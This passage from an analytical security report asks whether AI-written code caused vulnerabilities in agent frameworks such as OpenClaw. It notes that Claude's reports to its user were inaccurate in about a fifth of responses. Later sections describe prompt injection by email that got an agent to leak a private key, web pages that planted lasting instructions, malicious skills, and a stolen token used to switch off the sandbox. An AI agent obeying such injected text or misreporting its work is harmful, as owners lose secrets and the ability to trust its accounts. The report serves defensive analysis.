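*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) summarizes the evidence on how closely AI-written tests follow the code. Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests written by language models tend to check for what a program does, even when its developers intended something else. In a follow-up study, writing the tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults they detected from 25% to about 14%. Most of this research used single functions and ordinary bugs, so the figures may differ for vulnerabilities in a large project.

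AI-written tests still catch many mistakes. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, studied a 21,000-line Python program and its 1,467 tests, all written by Claude. In 14.3% of the cases where Claude generated code, the tests caught a real error before the code was committed. Studies that look only at commits miss these errors, so they underestimate how many the tests catch.

But the 14.3% doesn't show how many errors the tests missed. The program recovers data formats from Apple's compiled software. Many mistakes in such a program would make its output visibly wrong, while faulty permission checks are rarely so obvious.

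Leith also checked the accuracy of what Claude told the user. Its statements were 94.3% accurate when it reported or verified a fact, but only 79.4% accurate when it proposed a design fix. Between a fifth and a quarter of its responses contained at least one inaccuracy. Developers who ask the agent about the code instead of reading it themselves may not notice these errors.

### More changes than people can read

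Reading 600 commits a day at five minutes each would take 50 hours, a full day's work for more than six people. A single maintainer cannot do this, but a company can spread the work among its staff.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from about 21 pull requests a month to 44.

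| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (starting level = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing (starting level = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more code in total, but a smaller share of it. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. The number that received a written human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so each review had more to cover.

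Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects.

Changes that are later undone, like bug fixes, are an especially poor guide to vulnerabilities. The share of changes that are undone can also stay flat while their number rises. The estimated number of changes that undid earlier work rose 1.4-fold per developer, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

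*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers about 2,100 public repositories from 224 organizations, mostly prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detected AI use. The review rate for those with detected AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

Human comments per thousand lines fell much more sharply. By June 2026, they were at 36% of their early-2024 level for AI pull requests and 46% for other pull requests. Human-written code therefore seems to be getting less attention too, although some of the pull requests without detected AI use probably contained AI code.

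*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of agents' work had become more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests in its sample had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human pull requests.

However, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agent pull requests. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on whether this counts as independent review. The developer didn't write the code, so reading it carefully is a real check. But the developer did write the request to the agent, and may not notice a security rule that the request left out.

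### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

Code quality problems can persist after the speed gains from AI tools fade. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed high. The warnings measure code quality and are not a count of vulnerabilities.

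The extra warnings came mainly from the extra code. After accounting for project size, the researchers found that adopting Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. The result for warnings is what the formula would predict if AI produced more code without making each line worse. The added complexity is a separate problem because complicated code takes longer to review. The researchers also estimated that doubling a project's complexity reduced the lines added later by 64.5%.

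Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when its agent features were new or did not yet exist. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) found similar results for autonomous coding agents. Warnings and complexity rose in all the settings studied, but development sped up meaningfully only in projects that had not used AI tools before.

### Mistakes in packages

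Reviewers and tests usually examine a project's source code, but users install a package built from it. Claude Code's source leaked in March 2026 through a 59.8 MB source map, a debugging file that links a finished program to its original code. The map contained the full text of about 1,900 files, including some internal database addresses.

Xie says a known bug in Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, made the faulty packaging rule more harmful by producing source maps in finished builds. Xie relies on press and blog accounts of the leak.

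Ordinary tests would not have caught the mistake, because the program worked. A person or an automatic check had to look through the package for files that did not belong. Xie argues that coding agents make such omissions more likely, because users ask them to add things and rarely ask what to leave out. For example, an agent might create a debugging file, and nobody might ask it to keep that file out of the package. This is plausible, but Xie doesn't show that AI wrote the faulty packaging rule, and people forget such rules too.

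Projects also install packages that other people have written, and language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Anyone with an email address can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript packages. If someone registers a name that a model invented and uploads malware under it, a developer who follows the model's suggestion will install the malware.

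Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five models on almost 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same rate as for the commercial models of 2024. All five models produced the same 104 nonexistent names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models.

So far, few people seem to be taking advantage of this. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months. Churilov had accidentally left a list of invented names public during that time, but the names on it were registered no more often than unpublished ones. If every invented name were equally common, only two or three answers in 10,000 would include one registered in those six months.

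At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it, and someone registered another of the names and used it for malware after Churilov ran the tests. If a coding agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist, it gets an error and can correct itself, but once somebody has registered the name, the installation succeeds without warning.

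### How the effects combine

Suppose a project triples the amount of code it writes, with the same number of flaws per line, while the share of flaws it catches falls from 80% to 60%:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lines written a month | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Flaws per 1,000 lines | 1 | 1 |
| Flaws written | 10 | 30 |
| Share caught before release | 80% | 60% |
| Flaws released | 2 | 12 |

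The project now releases six times as many flaws as before, because it produces three times as much code and the share of flaws that gets through checking doubles from 20% to 40%. If AI-written code also had 1.14 times as many flaws per line, the increase would be 6.8 times. The number could rise further if released flaws are copied into new code.

The threefold increase is realistic, since pull requests slightly more than tripled at the company with 802 developers. The fall from 80% to 60% is invented. The company's records show that people reviewed a smaller share of the changes, but not what share of the flaws its human and AI reviewers caught together. Premise 3 is therefore well supported for human reading at that company and for OpenClaw, whose main developer ships code without reading it. It is less certain for checking as a whole, because automatic checks can grow along with the code.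 To keep releasing only two flaws a month, the project in this example would need to catch 28 of its 30 flaws, or 93%, with the help of those checks.

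## Whether AI authorship caused the flaws

Premise 4 is that writing code quickly with AI caused the flaws found in agent frameworks. OpenClaw has a great deal of AI-written code and hundreds of advisories, but that alone doesn't show that the AI-written code caused the flaws. To show that, someone has to find the change that introduced each flaw and work out who or what wrote that change.

### Tracing a flaw back to its author

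Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public tracker of vulnerabilities that came from AI-written code. It covers all kinds of software and starts with advisories from May 2025. The tracker works backward from each advisory:

1. It collects advisories from public databases, including GitHub's and the NVD.
2. It looks for the commit that fixed the flaw, using links in the advisory or searching for commits that mention the advisory's number.
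3. It looks for the introducing commit, the change that first put the flaw into the project. Git, the program that stores a project's history, can show which commit last changed any line, so the tracker looks up the lines that the fix altered.
4. It searches the introducing commit for an authorship trace, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address.
5. A language model studies the fix to understand the flaw, then judges whether the AI-marked commit caused it or merely touched the same file.

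Many flaws cannot be traced this way. The tracker found a fix for only 24% of the advisories it scanned. OpenClaw's records are better, but Zhang and colleagues still could not find the fix for 130 of their 602 advisories. Looking up old lines also works poorly when the flaw is a missing check, because the fix may be almost entirely new lines, as OpenClaw's sandbox fix was.

Traces of AI tools can also be misleading. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched security fixes for signs of AI tools and discarded 29 of 498 matching advisories because "Devin" referred to one of two human programmers, not the AI agent. The Georgia Tech tracker also looks for Devin in co-author lines, so its Devin cases need the same check.

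The model that makes the judgment in the last step can also be wrong. Vibe Security Radar says its checker is a lightweight model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and warns that the model may misjudge borderline cases. In its *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), that model confirmed an AI-marked commit as the cause of an OpenClaw flaw. But it described the flaw as a missing check on Telegram messages, while the commit had added code for Feishu, a workplace chat service. More recent verdicts come from GPT-5.4, which can search the project's history before it decides.

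Georgia Tech SSLab's tracker had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools by 24 March 2026, when its coverage ends, and rated 43 of them high or critical. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* gives about 18 cases for 2025 and 56 for the first three months of 2026, including 35 in March. Claude Code accounted for 27 of the March cases. The tracker's founder, Hanqing Zhao, explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that this is mostly because Claude Code "always leaves a signature", while Copilot's inline suggestions leave none.

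Zhao's team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of the more than 300 advisories OpenClaw had at the time. He says developers had stripped out most of the AI traces. A simpler explanation for many of the gaps may be that Steinberger relied mainly on Codex, which rarely leaves a trace in the final history. If so, the 20 cases mostly concern contributors who used Claude Code, and provide little evidence about the code Steinberger's own agents wrote.

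Another method relies on what developers say about their own bugs. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) searched commit messages from January 2022 to October 2025 for phrases such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot" and found 914 candidates to inspect by hand. This works even if the original commit has no trace of AI use, but only when the person fixing the bug knew that AI had written the code and mentioned it. Neither method works well for functions that people and AI wrote together, line by line, which are common in real projects according to *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026).

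### The Feishu allowlist

OpenClaw's documentation described the Feishu allowlist as a list of account IDs. According to GitHub's *GHSA-J4XF-96QF-RX69* (2026), the code also compared the entries with display names, as in the Nextcloud Talk adapter, so a stranger could get in by setting their display name to a permitted ID. Version 2026.2.22 fixed the flaw by comparing only IDs. NVD's *CVE-2026-32021* (2026) classifies the flaw as "incorrect authorization".

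Georgia Tech's tracker lists this flaw under Claude Code. The flaw probably came from a commit on 5 February 2026 that added a Feishu plugin, including its sender checks, and named Claude Opus 4.5 as co-author. The tracker attributes another flaw in the plugin to the same commit. Vibe Security Radar's *CVE-2026-22171* (2026) gives the full evidence.

In that case, the plugin used part of an incoming message to name a temporary file without cleaning it first, so OpenClaw could write the file outside the intended folder. All the lines the fix changed dated from the February commit. GPT-5.4 then examined the Feishu code that the plugin had replaced. That code handled files differently and did not have the flaw, so the model confirmed the February commit as the cause, with 95% confidence.

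This is good evidence that the flaw entered OpenClaw with that commit, but weaker evidence that Claude wrote the faulty lines. The commit's title is "replace built-in SDK with community plugin", and OpenClaw describes the Feishu plugin as community maintained, so some of the code may have come from a separate project. In that case, Claude might only have helped to move it, and OpenClaw's history would not show who wrote it.

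Someone later rewrote this part of the plugin and repeated the flaw. The tracker labels the rewrite as human, but that may only mean that the commit showed no trace of AI use. If a person did write it, human authorship did not prevent the flaw.

### One model and many adapters

Suwansathit and colleagues attributed 13 advisories in the February set to adapters that trusted a changeable name. Perhaps the same model wrote many of the adapters and made the same mistake each time. This is only an inference, because nobody has traced who or what wrote the code behind all 13 flaws.

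Zhao makes a similar argument about software in general, that millions of developers who use the same models will get the same bugs in different projects. This would explain why the mistake appeared in so many adapters despite the platforms' clear documentation. The Feishu flaw fits this explanation particularly well because it contradicted OpenClaw's own documentation, so it was probably not a feature that somebody had requested.

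But the Telegram and Nextcloud Talk developers apparently wanted the agent to accept names, so either a person or an AI would have produced the flaw by following instructions. The mistake could also have spread from one early adapter to the rest through copying, since both people and coding agents use existing code as a guide.

More than one model was also involved, since the Feishu commit names Claude, not Codex. The explanation could still hold if different models tend to make the same mistakes, as they did when inventing package names in Churilov's tests.

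The order in which the adapters appeared would help distinguish these explanations. If copying spread the mistake, it should start in one adapter and appear in later ones written by people who had seen the first. If the models caused it, it should also appear in adapters written without looking at OpenClaw's code.

### Why 78 cases settle little

The tracker scanned 46,831 advisories and found fixes for about 11,200 (24%). The 78 AI cases are 0.7% of those with fixes. Claude Code alone made more than 4% of public commits on GitHub in February, according to Zhao. At face value, AI-written code seems to cause about a sixth as many vulnerabilities as its share of commits would suggest.

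Zhao rejects this reading. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, he calls the total, then 74, a lower bound and says the low number "reflects detection blind spots, not superior AI code quality". He is right that the comparison doesn't show that AI code is safer, but blind spots are only part of the problem.

The age of the flawed code matters because an advisory from March 2026 may concern a line written in 2016, before coding agents existed. The right comparison is therefore with AI's share of commits when the flawed code was written, which was usually far below 4%. If only one in six of the flaws came from code recent enough for a coding agent to have written it, the 78 cases would make up 4.2% of those flaws, about the same as Claude Code's share of commits.

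Security fixes are always recent, and traces of AI use are more common in them. Segal and colleagues found evidence of AI tools in the fixes for 1.8% to 3.7% of the advisories published each month in the first half of 2026. They considered only GitHub-reviewed advisories, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the 0.7%.

Missing traces affect both sides of the comparison, because the 4% figure presumably also counts only commits that Claude Code signed. If developers everywhere removed the same proportion of traces, AI's share of flaws and its share of commits would be too low by the same factor, and the comparison would still be fair. Missing traces make AI look safer only if they are more common in projects that publish advisories. This is plausible, because squash merging is common in large projects and can erase traces.

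The commits and the advisories also come from very different projects. Segal and colleagues matched more than 31,000 reviewed advisories to 7,739 repositories, while Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories for AI commits. If someone uses Claude Code to build a personal website, every signed commit counts toward the 4%, but nobody is likely to publish an advisory about the site.

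Zhao estimates that there are five to ten times as many AI cases as were found, or roughly 400 to 700. The table shows how much the result depends on such assumptions.

| Assumption | AI's share of flaws with a known fix |
|---|---|
| Only the 78 traced cases came from AI | 0.7% |
| The same 78 cases, counting only recent code (one flaw in six) | 4.2% |
| 400 cases came from AI | 3.6% |
| 700 cases came from AI | 6.2% |

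These shares fall on both sides of 4%, so the data don't show whether AI code is safer than human code, equally safe or more dangerous. The shares in the last two rows may be too high, since some of the estimated cases could be among the advisories without a known fix.

Zhao based his estimate on projects like OpenClaw, where he could confirm about 20 cases but believed that AI had written much of the code. His estimate therefore assumes premise 4, that AI caused many of the flaws that nobody could trace.

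### Powers, fame and bug-hunting

OpenClaw might have had many of the same flaws whoever wrote it, because an agent has to take messages from outside, fetch web pages and run commands. Each of these is dangerous and needs a check that someone can forget. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026), a harshly critical blog post, observes that missing permission checks recurred with each new platform OpenClaw supported.

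*OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026), from the Chinese company 360's Vulnerability Research Institute, reports 23 confirmed vulnerabilities across OpenClaw and ten related products. Some of these products were written from scratch and contained none of OpenClaw's code, but they had similar flaws. One used an unchecked file name from a Feishu message, much as OpenClaw's plugin did. Another tried to block requests to internal network addresses but missed an unusual way of writing them, as OpenClaw had.

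The 360 researchers blame the shared design, but they don't establish who or what wrote the rewritten products. If the same AI models wrote them, that could explain the resemblance just as well. The researchers also blame vibe coding for some of OpenClaw's own problems, so their findings don't separate the two causes.

Fame is another rival explanation, but it affects how many flaws people find rather than how many exist. Suwansathit and colleagues link the wave of OpenClaw advisories from March onward to a better disclosure process and more researchers. Automated tools also contributed. Flyingpenguin reports that OpenClaw published 39 advisories on 17 April and attributes much of that batch to a single tool.

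Reported vulnerabilities rose across the whole industry in 2026. GitHub's database of reviewed advisories gained 10,492 entries by 23 September, up from between 3,376 and 3,693 in each of the previous three years. OpenClaw had the most of any project, at 629, but the total without it would still be more than two and a half times that of any of those years.

Epoch AI, a research group, counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 major software organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux. The monthly record had been about 490 before April, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities by itself. The count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Much of these organizations' code was written before coding agents existed, so the increase probably comes mainly from better and more determined searching. Epoch AI attributes at least part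 of it to AI making flaws easier to find.

That surge came too late to explain OpenClaw's busiest month, February, although AI bug-hunting had already begun by then with AISLE's system. Searching also can't explain why the flaws existed. It only makes it unfair to compare OpenClaw's total with that of a project that few people examined, or that people examined before these tools existed.

### Frameworks that began before coding agents

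Several popular frameworks are older than Claude Code and Codex, so their developers could not have handed whole features to an autonomous coding agent at the start, though they may have used AI to complete lines or answer questions. The table lists the number of CVEs that the security company Expel tracks for each of these frameworks.

| Framework | Began | Main use | CVEs tracked by Expel |
|---|---|---|---|
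| n8n | 2019 | Automating tasks across different apps | 161 |
| LangChain | October 2022 | Building programs around language models | 55 or 82 |
| Langflow | 2023 | Designing agents with a visual editor | 121 |
| Flowise | 2023 | Designing agents with a visual editor | 96 |
| OpenClaw | November 2025 | Running a personal agent | 96 or 102 |

The kinds of flaw are familiar. Expel traces six serious flaws in Langflow to the same failure, in which code runs a program or workflow for a user without checking who is asking or what that person may do. One Langflow function checked that users had logged in but not that they owned the workflow they wanted to run. Flowise could pass user-supplied settings to code that executed them. Fort's summary of the OpenClaw flaws, "is this caller authorized?", would fit many of these flaws too.

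Some of the flaws date from before autonomous coding agents were in common use. LangChain had a remote code execution flaw in 2023, which let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, and Flowise had a similar one in 2024. Dangerous flaws can therefore arise without coding agents. Later flaws in the same projects are weaker evidence of this, because AI may have written some of the newer code.

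The totals are much less useful. Expel gives two different totals each for LangChain and OpenClaw, while *Dangerous by default* reports only about 20 flaws for LangChain. Expel's totals for OpenClaw are also far below the 608 that stack.watch listed in September. Expel may have tracked a larger share of n8n's flaws than of OpenClaw's, so the table doesn't show that n8n has had more.

Age and scrutiny affect the comparison in opposite directions. The older frameworks have had years to accumulate reports, but OpenClaw attracted more attention in its first months, partly from AI tools that didn't exist when LangChain was new. Software written without a coding agent can also have many advisories. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, came out in 2015 and has 421 reviewed advisories, the second-highest number in the data Segal and colleagues collected.

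OpenClaw's advisories still accumulated unusually quickly. The older frameworks show that the same kinds of flaw can arise without coding agents, but they don't show how many flaws OpenClaw would have had if people had written it by hand.

### Three imagined OpenClaws

Authorship can be separated from speed by comparing three hypothetical versions of OpenClaw with the same features and powers as the original. The same auditors spend the same amount of time on each. In the slow versions, someone reads every change carefully, and in the hasty one nobody does. The figures below are invented, except that the AI-written version has 1.14 times as many flaws as the slow hand-written one, the ratio that Xia and Miller found for security findings per line.

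| Version | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Hand-written slowly | 100 |
| Hand-written in haste | 300 |
| AI-written slowly | 114 |

The real OpenClaw was written by AI in haste, so in this example it would have 342 vulnerabilities if the two effects simply multiply. It would have 42 fewer if people had written the same code just as hastily, and 228 fewer if the AI's code had been written slowly and read carefully, so haste adds more vulnerabilities here than AI authorship does.

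The conclusion would reverse if the hasty hand-written version had 114 flaws and the slow AI-written version had 300, because authorship would then matter far more than pace. Haste could also do more harm in an AI-written project than in a hand-written one, because coding agents copy insecure code that nobody has read.

The hasty hand-written version is also unrealistic because, with the tenfold gain in Willison's example, it would take about ten people working by hand to match one person with coding agents. A single hurried programmer would have finished only about a tenth of OpenClaw in the same time, with perhaps 30 flaws.

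If the comparison is with that smaller program, AI is responsible for most of the 342 flaws, because most of the code would not have existed without it. AI would have this effect even if it wrote slightly safer code than people do. Someone choosing between two frameworks with the same features needs to know which code is safer, but anyone worried about the total number of insecure agents also has to consider how many more people can now build one.

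Georgia Tech's tracker can't separate these effects. At best, it shows that AI-written code introduced a particular flaw, not whether a person would have avoided it or a careful reader would have caught it. Premise 4 therefore has direct support for about 20 of OpenClaw's flaws, in the narrow sense that AI-marked commits introduced them. AI's speed plausibly led to many more flaws, given how much unread code Steinberger released, but nobody has measured how many.

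Better records from OpenClaw would help. For each advisory, researchers would need to know who or what wrote the faulty code, what the prompt said, and whether anyone read the code before release. Some of this information may exist, because Steinberger asks contributors for their prompts. With these records, researchers could compare the flaw rates of read and unread AI code within one project, where the design and public attention are largely the same. OpenClaw may contain too little hand-written code to compare AI-written and human-written code in the same way.

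An experiment could provide the missing evidence. Researchers could ask programmers to write a new channel adapter, randomly assigning each to work with a coding agent or by hand, with either a tight deadline or plenty of time to review the code. Auditors who didn't know which group had written each adapter would then look for flaws. Deng and colleagues have done part of this by giving old requests to newer models, but they didn't give the requests to people.

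The display-name mistake would be a good test of whether AI authorship caused the flaws. If hurried programmers working by hand also let the agent accept changeable names, the deadline or the request would be the more likely cause. If the mistake appeared mainly in adapters written by coding agents, even when people had plenty of time to review them, that would be strong evidence that the coding agents caused it.

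## What a framework flaw means for a deployed agent

Premise 5 is that flaws in a framework make deployed agents less safe. Flaws in any program can do harm, so the premise matters most if a flaw does more damage in an agent framework than in an ordinary program, and if attackers exploit such flaws.

### Ordinary mistakes with unusual authority

Zhang and colleagues describe the flaws in agent frameworks as ordinary software faults that become dangerous because of the framework's authority. Every part of OpenClaw runs with its user's full rights, so one missing check can let a stranger's text directly trigger a command or the use of a stored password.

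Like most programs on a personal computer, an agent framework runs with its user's rights. But it also has a feature for running commands that arrive by message, so an attacker only has to get past the check on who may use that feature. A photo editor has no such feature, so an attacker would first have to find an error that makes it run their code.

A cautious model, vetted skills and a sandbox don't protect against faults in the code that connects them. Zhang and colleagues add that a harmless skill can do as much damage as a malicious one if it brings in outside text and OpenClaw saves that text to the agent's memory without sanitizing it.

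They also cite OpenClaw flaws that a well-behaved model would not prevent. In one, an error message could include a Telegram web address containing a secret, which could leak even if the model never saw the message. In another, OpenClaw inserted the name of a project folder into the model's basic instructions, so whoever named the folder could add to them. The second example is weaker because the folder name reaches the model, and a model that ignored instructions in it would reduce the risk.

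The argument also fits some flaws much better than others. Of the 446 OpenClaw advisories for which Zhang and colleagues recovered the faulty code, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. About a third were therefore high or critical, and that share would be far larger if every missing check gave a stranger control of the owner's computer. The Trail of Bits audit found 2 high, 16 medium and 6 low flaws, according to ClawBeat.

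### Safeguards that an attacker could switch off

CVE-2026-25253 is a flaw in the web page that owners use to control OpenClaw. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the page took a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected to that address as soon as it loaded, and sent the owner's access token. NIST's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) adds that it did so without asking the owner. An attacker could therefore get the token if the owner opened a link containing the address of the attacker's server.

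The company depthfirst found the flaw with an automated code scanner, which it sells. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (depthfirst, 2026) explains that each step was safe in isolation. Owners sometimes need to enter a new gateway address, the page has to connect to a gateway, and the gateway needs a token to recognize the owner. The code for these steps was in three files, so a careful reviewer reading one file at a time could have approved them all.

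A malicious page in the owner's browser could use the token even if OpenClaw's gateway accepted only local connections. The browser can reach programs on its own machine, and the gateway did not check which website had opened a connection.

The token also let the attacker change OpenClaw's settings, including whether the agent asks before running a command and whether commands run in the sandbox. The attacker could therefore turn the sandbox off without finding a flaw in it.

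This would be true of any sandbox, however well built, if the framework decided when to use it. The safeguards are settings in the software they are supposed to restrain, so someone who controls the settings also controls the safeguards. The agent can also change the settings, as it could when OpenClaw's settings guard relied on an incomplete denylist.

GitLab gives CVE-2026-25253 a severity score of 8.8. OpenClaw version 2026.1.29 fixed it by asking the owner to confirm before the page connects to a new address. This protects the token but, as depthfirst describes the fix, does not limit what someone with a token can do. OpenClaw also had the same kind of mistake in tool calls that could send its token to an unchecked gateway.

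### Three routes to harm

MITRE (2026) investigated four OpenClaw cases from January and February: CVE-2026-25253, a prompt injection, a malicious skill, and a set of control pages that their owners had left open to the internet. The table compares the three kinds of attack.

| Route | What goes wrong | Would correct framework code prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | The framework allows something that its own rules forbid | Yes |
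| Prompt injection | The model follows instructions in outside text | No, but working restrictions limit the damage |
| Malicious skill | The owner installs instructions or code from an attacker | Usually not, if the design gives skills the owner's authority |

The open control pages belong partly in more than one row. OpenClaw trusted connections from its own machine, and a forwarding program could make every visitor look local, as with the Twilio adapter. The owner had set up the forwarding program badly, but trusting every local connection was also risky. Fogel and Cohen (2026) add that OpenClaw had authentication turned off by default until late January.

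Prompt injection does not require a coding mistake. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* describes a test by Matvey Kukuy, the head of Archestra.AI, who emailed hidden instructions to an inbox connected to OpenClaw. When he asked the agent to check the mail, it gave him a private key from the computer. The agent was allowed to read the email and the key, and to reply.

According to Li and colleagues, injection is especially dangerous when an agent has private data, reads text from outsiders, and can act on or communicate with outside services. An agent that answers its owner's email meets all three conditions, and better code cannot remove them without removing the feature.

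### How a flaw widens an injection

Code quality still affects how much an injection can do. Suppose the owner lets the agent read only the downloads folder and run only a few listed commands. The electricity bill in that folder contains hidden instructions. The table shows what the model could do if it followed them, depending on the state of the framework.

| State of the framework | What the injection could achieve |
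|---|---|
| All restrictions work | A false answer, or misuse of the permitted files and commands |
| The command allowlist misreads some commands | Commands that the owner never permitted |
| The settings guard misses an important setting | Fewer restrictions on every later request |
| Memory keeps outside text as if it were the owner's | The same instructions again in later conversations |

OpenClaw had the kinds of flaws in the second and third rows. For the last row, MITRE found that it stored web pages, the owner's commands and skill output the same way, without recording how much to trust each or when it should expire.

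In MITRE's injection case, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page whose text imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to control the model. When the agent visited the page, it ran a program that added the researchers' instructions to the text the model would read in future. A single visit could therefore give an outsider lasting control of the agent.

Software meant to protect agents can have such flaws too. NVIDIA introduced NemoClaw as a security layer for companies that use OpenClaw. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, 2026) reports that a mistake in NemoClaw's network settings let websites reach Ollama, a program that runs language models on the owner's own computer. A website could then add permanent instructions to the template that Ollama uses to prepare text for the model. The model would always read those instructions,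 whereas ordinary prompt injection works only if the agent comes across the attacker's text.

Like the allowlist flaws, most of these flaws matter mainly to owners who configure their agents cautiously. If an agent runs every command without asking and outside the sandbox, an injection can already use nearly everything the agent can reach. Careless settings can therefore be as damaging as flawed code.

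### Malicious skills

Attackers began publishing malicious skills almost as soon as OpenClaw became popular. Kaspersky counted more than 230 published on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February 2026, with thousands of downloads. Koi Security found 341 among the 2,857 ClawHub skills it examined (12%), and later reports raised the total to 1,184, according to Li and colleagues. The later total came from a wider investigation, so it doesn't show how quickly the problem grew.

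Many of these skills were disguised as trading bots or financial assistants. Like the yahoofinance skill, they relied on the user to install malware by hand, so OpenClaw's command policy did not apply. The malware, presented as a tool called AuthTool, stole passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallet keys.

The registry was a more important weakness than OpenClaw's code. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* reports that the developers acknowledged they could not review the many submissions in time. Unread AI-written code poses a similar problem, but these unread submissions came from strangers, some of whom meant harm.

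In at least one case, flaws in the registry's software helped researchers make a poisoned skill look trustworthy. They published the skill as a demonstration, and MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. A download count helps an owner choose a skill only if the publisher can't manipulate it.

After the first wave, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new malicious skills in June, including two that stole information from Mac users.

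### The open database at Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and exchange messages. Its founder said on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" and that AI built the site from his idea of its architecture. At the end of January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz examined the site and found within minutes that anyone could read and change its whole database.

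Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains the mistake. Moltbook used Supabase, a database hosting service, and its web pages contained a key for connecting to the database. Supabase intends some keys to be public, and these are safe as long as the site's developer sets rules for which records each visitor may see or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave every visitor full access.

Moltbook's database held 1.5 million access tokens for agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Anyone with a token could post and send messages as that agent. The agents belonged to only about 17,000 owners, so the number of people affected was much smaller than the number of tokens. But some private messages contained keys for OpenAI's services, so the damage could have spread beyond Moltbook.

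A stolen token gave control of an agent's Moltbook account, but not of its owner's computer. Write access was more dangerous because an attacker could have put instructions into posts that thousands of agents were reading. An agent that followed them would have acted with whatever authority its owner had given it. A mistake in Moltbook could therefore have harmed even a person who ran a carefully written framework.

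The Wiz researchers confirmed that they could edit posts by editing one. They do not report any misuse by others. They first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last repair was in place by 01:00 the next day. The first repair protected the tokens and email addresses but still let anyone edit posts, and the researchers then found more open tables.

Wiz researcher Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that his team had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications. His remark is not enough to show that AI makes the mistake more common, because human developers also forget database rules and he gave no count of how often they do. Moltbook is an example of how much can depend on one missing setting when nobody has written the code by hand, as its founder said was the case there.

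### Agents reachable from the internet

Several companies have scanned the internet for OpenClaw installations. Their totals differ greatly, partly because adoption was growing quickly and partly because the companies counted different things.

| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Method or unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Control pages with one of OpenClaw's earlier names in the title | 21,639 |
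| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | Different installations seen over 13 days | More than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | Early in the year | Installations found by the time of its report | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard | February | Installations recognized by their responses, at the peak | 135,000 |
| Censys | 31 March | Installations recognized by their responses | 63,070 |

The Bitsight figure, which comes from Securonix, is not the number online at any one time, because owners kept starting and stopping installations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, the 40,214 installations used only 28,663 internet addresses, so counting addresses would have given a lower total.

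CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) compares the last two rows and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks. Owners may well have responded to the warnings, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the two rows come from different companies' scans. Censys's own totals nearly tripled between January and March, though Censys also changed its method.

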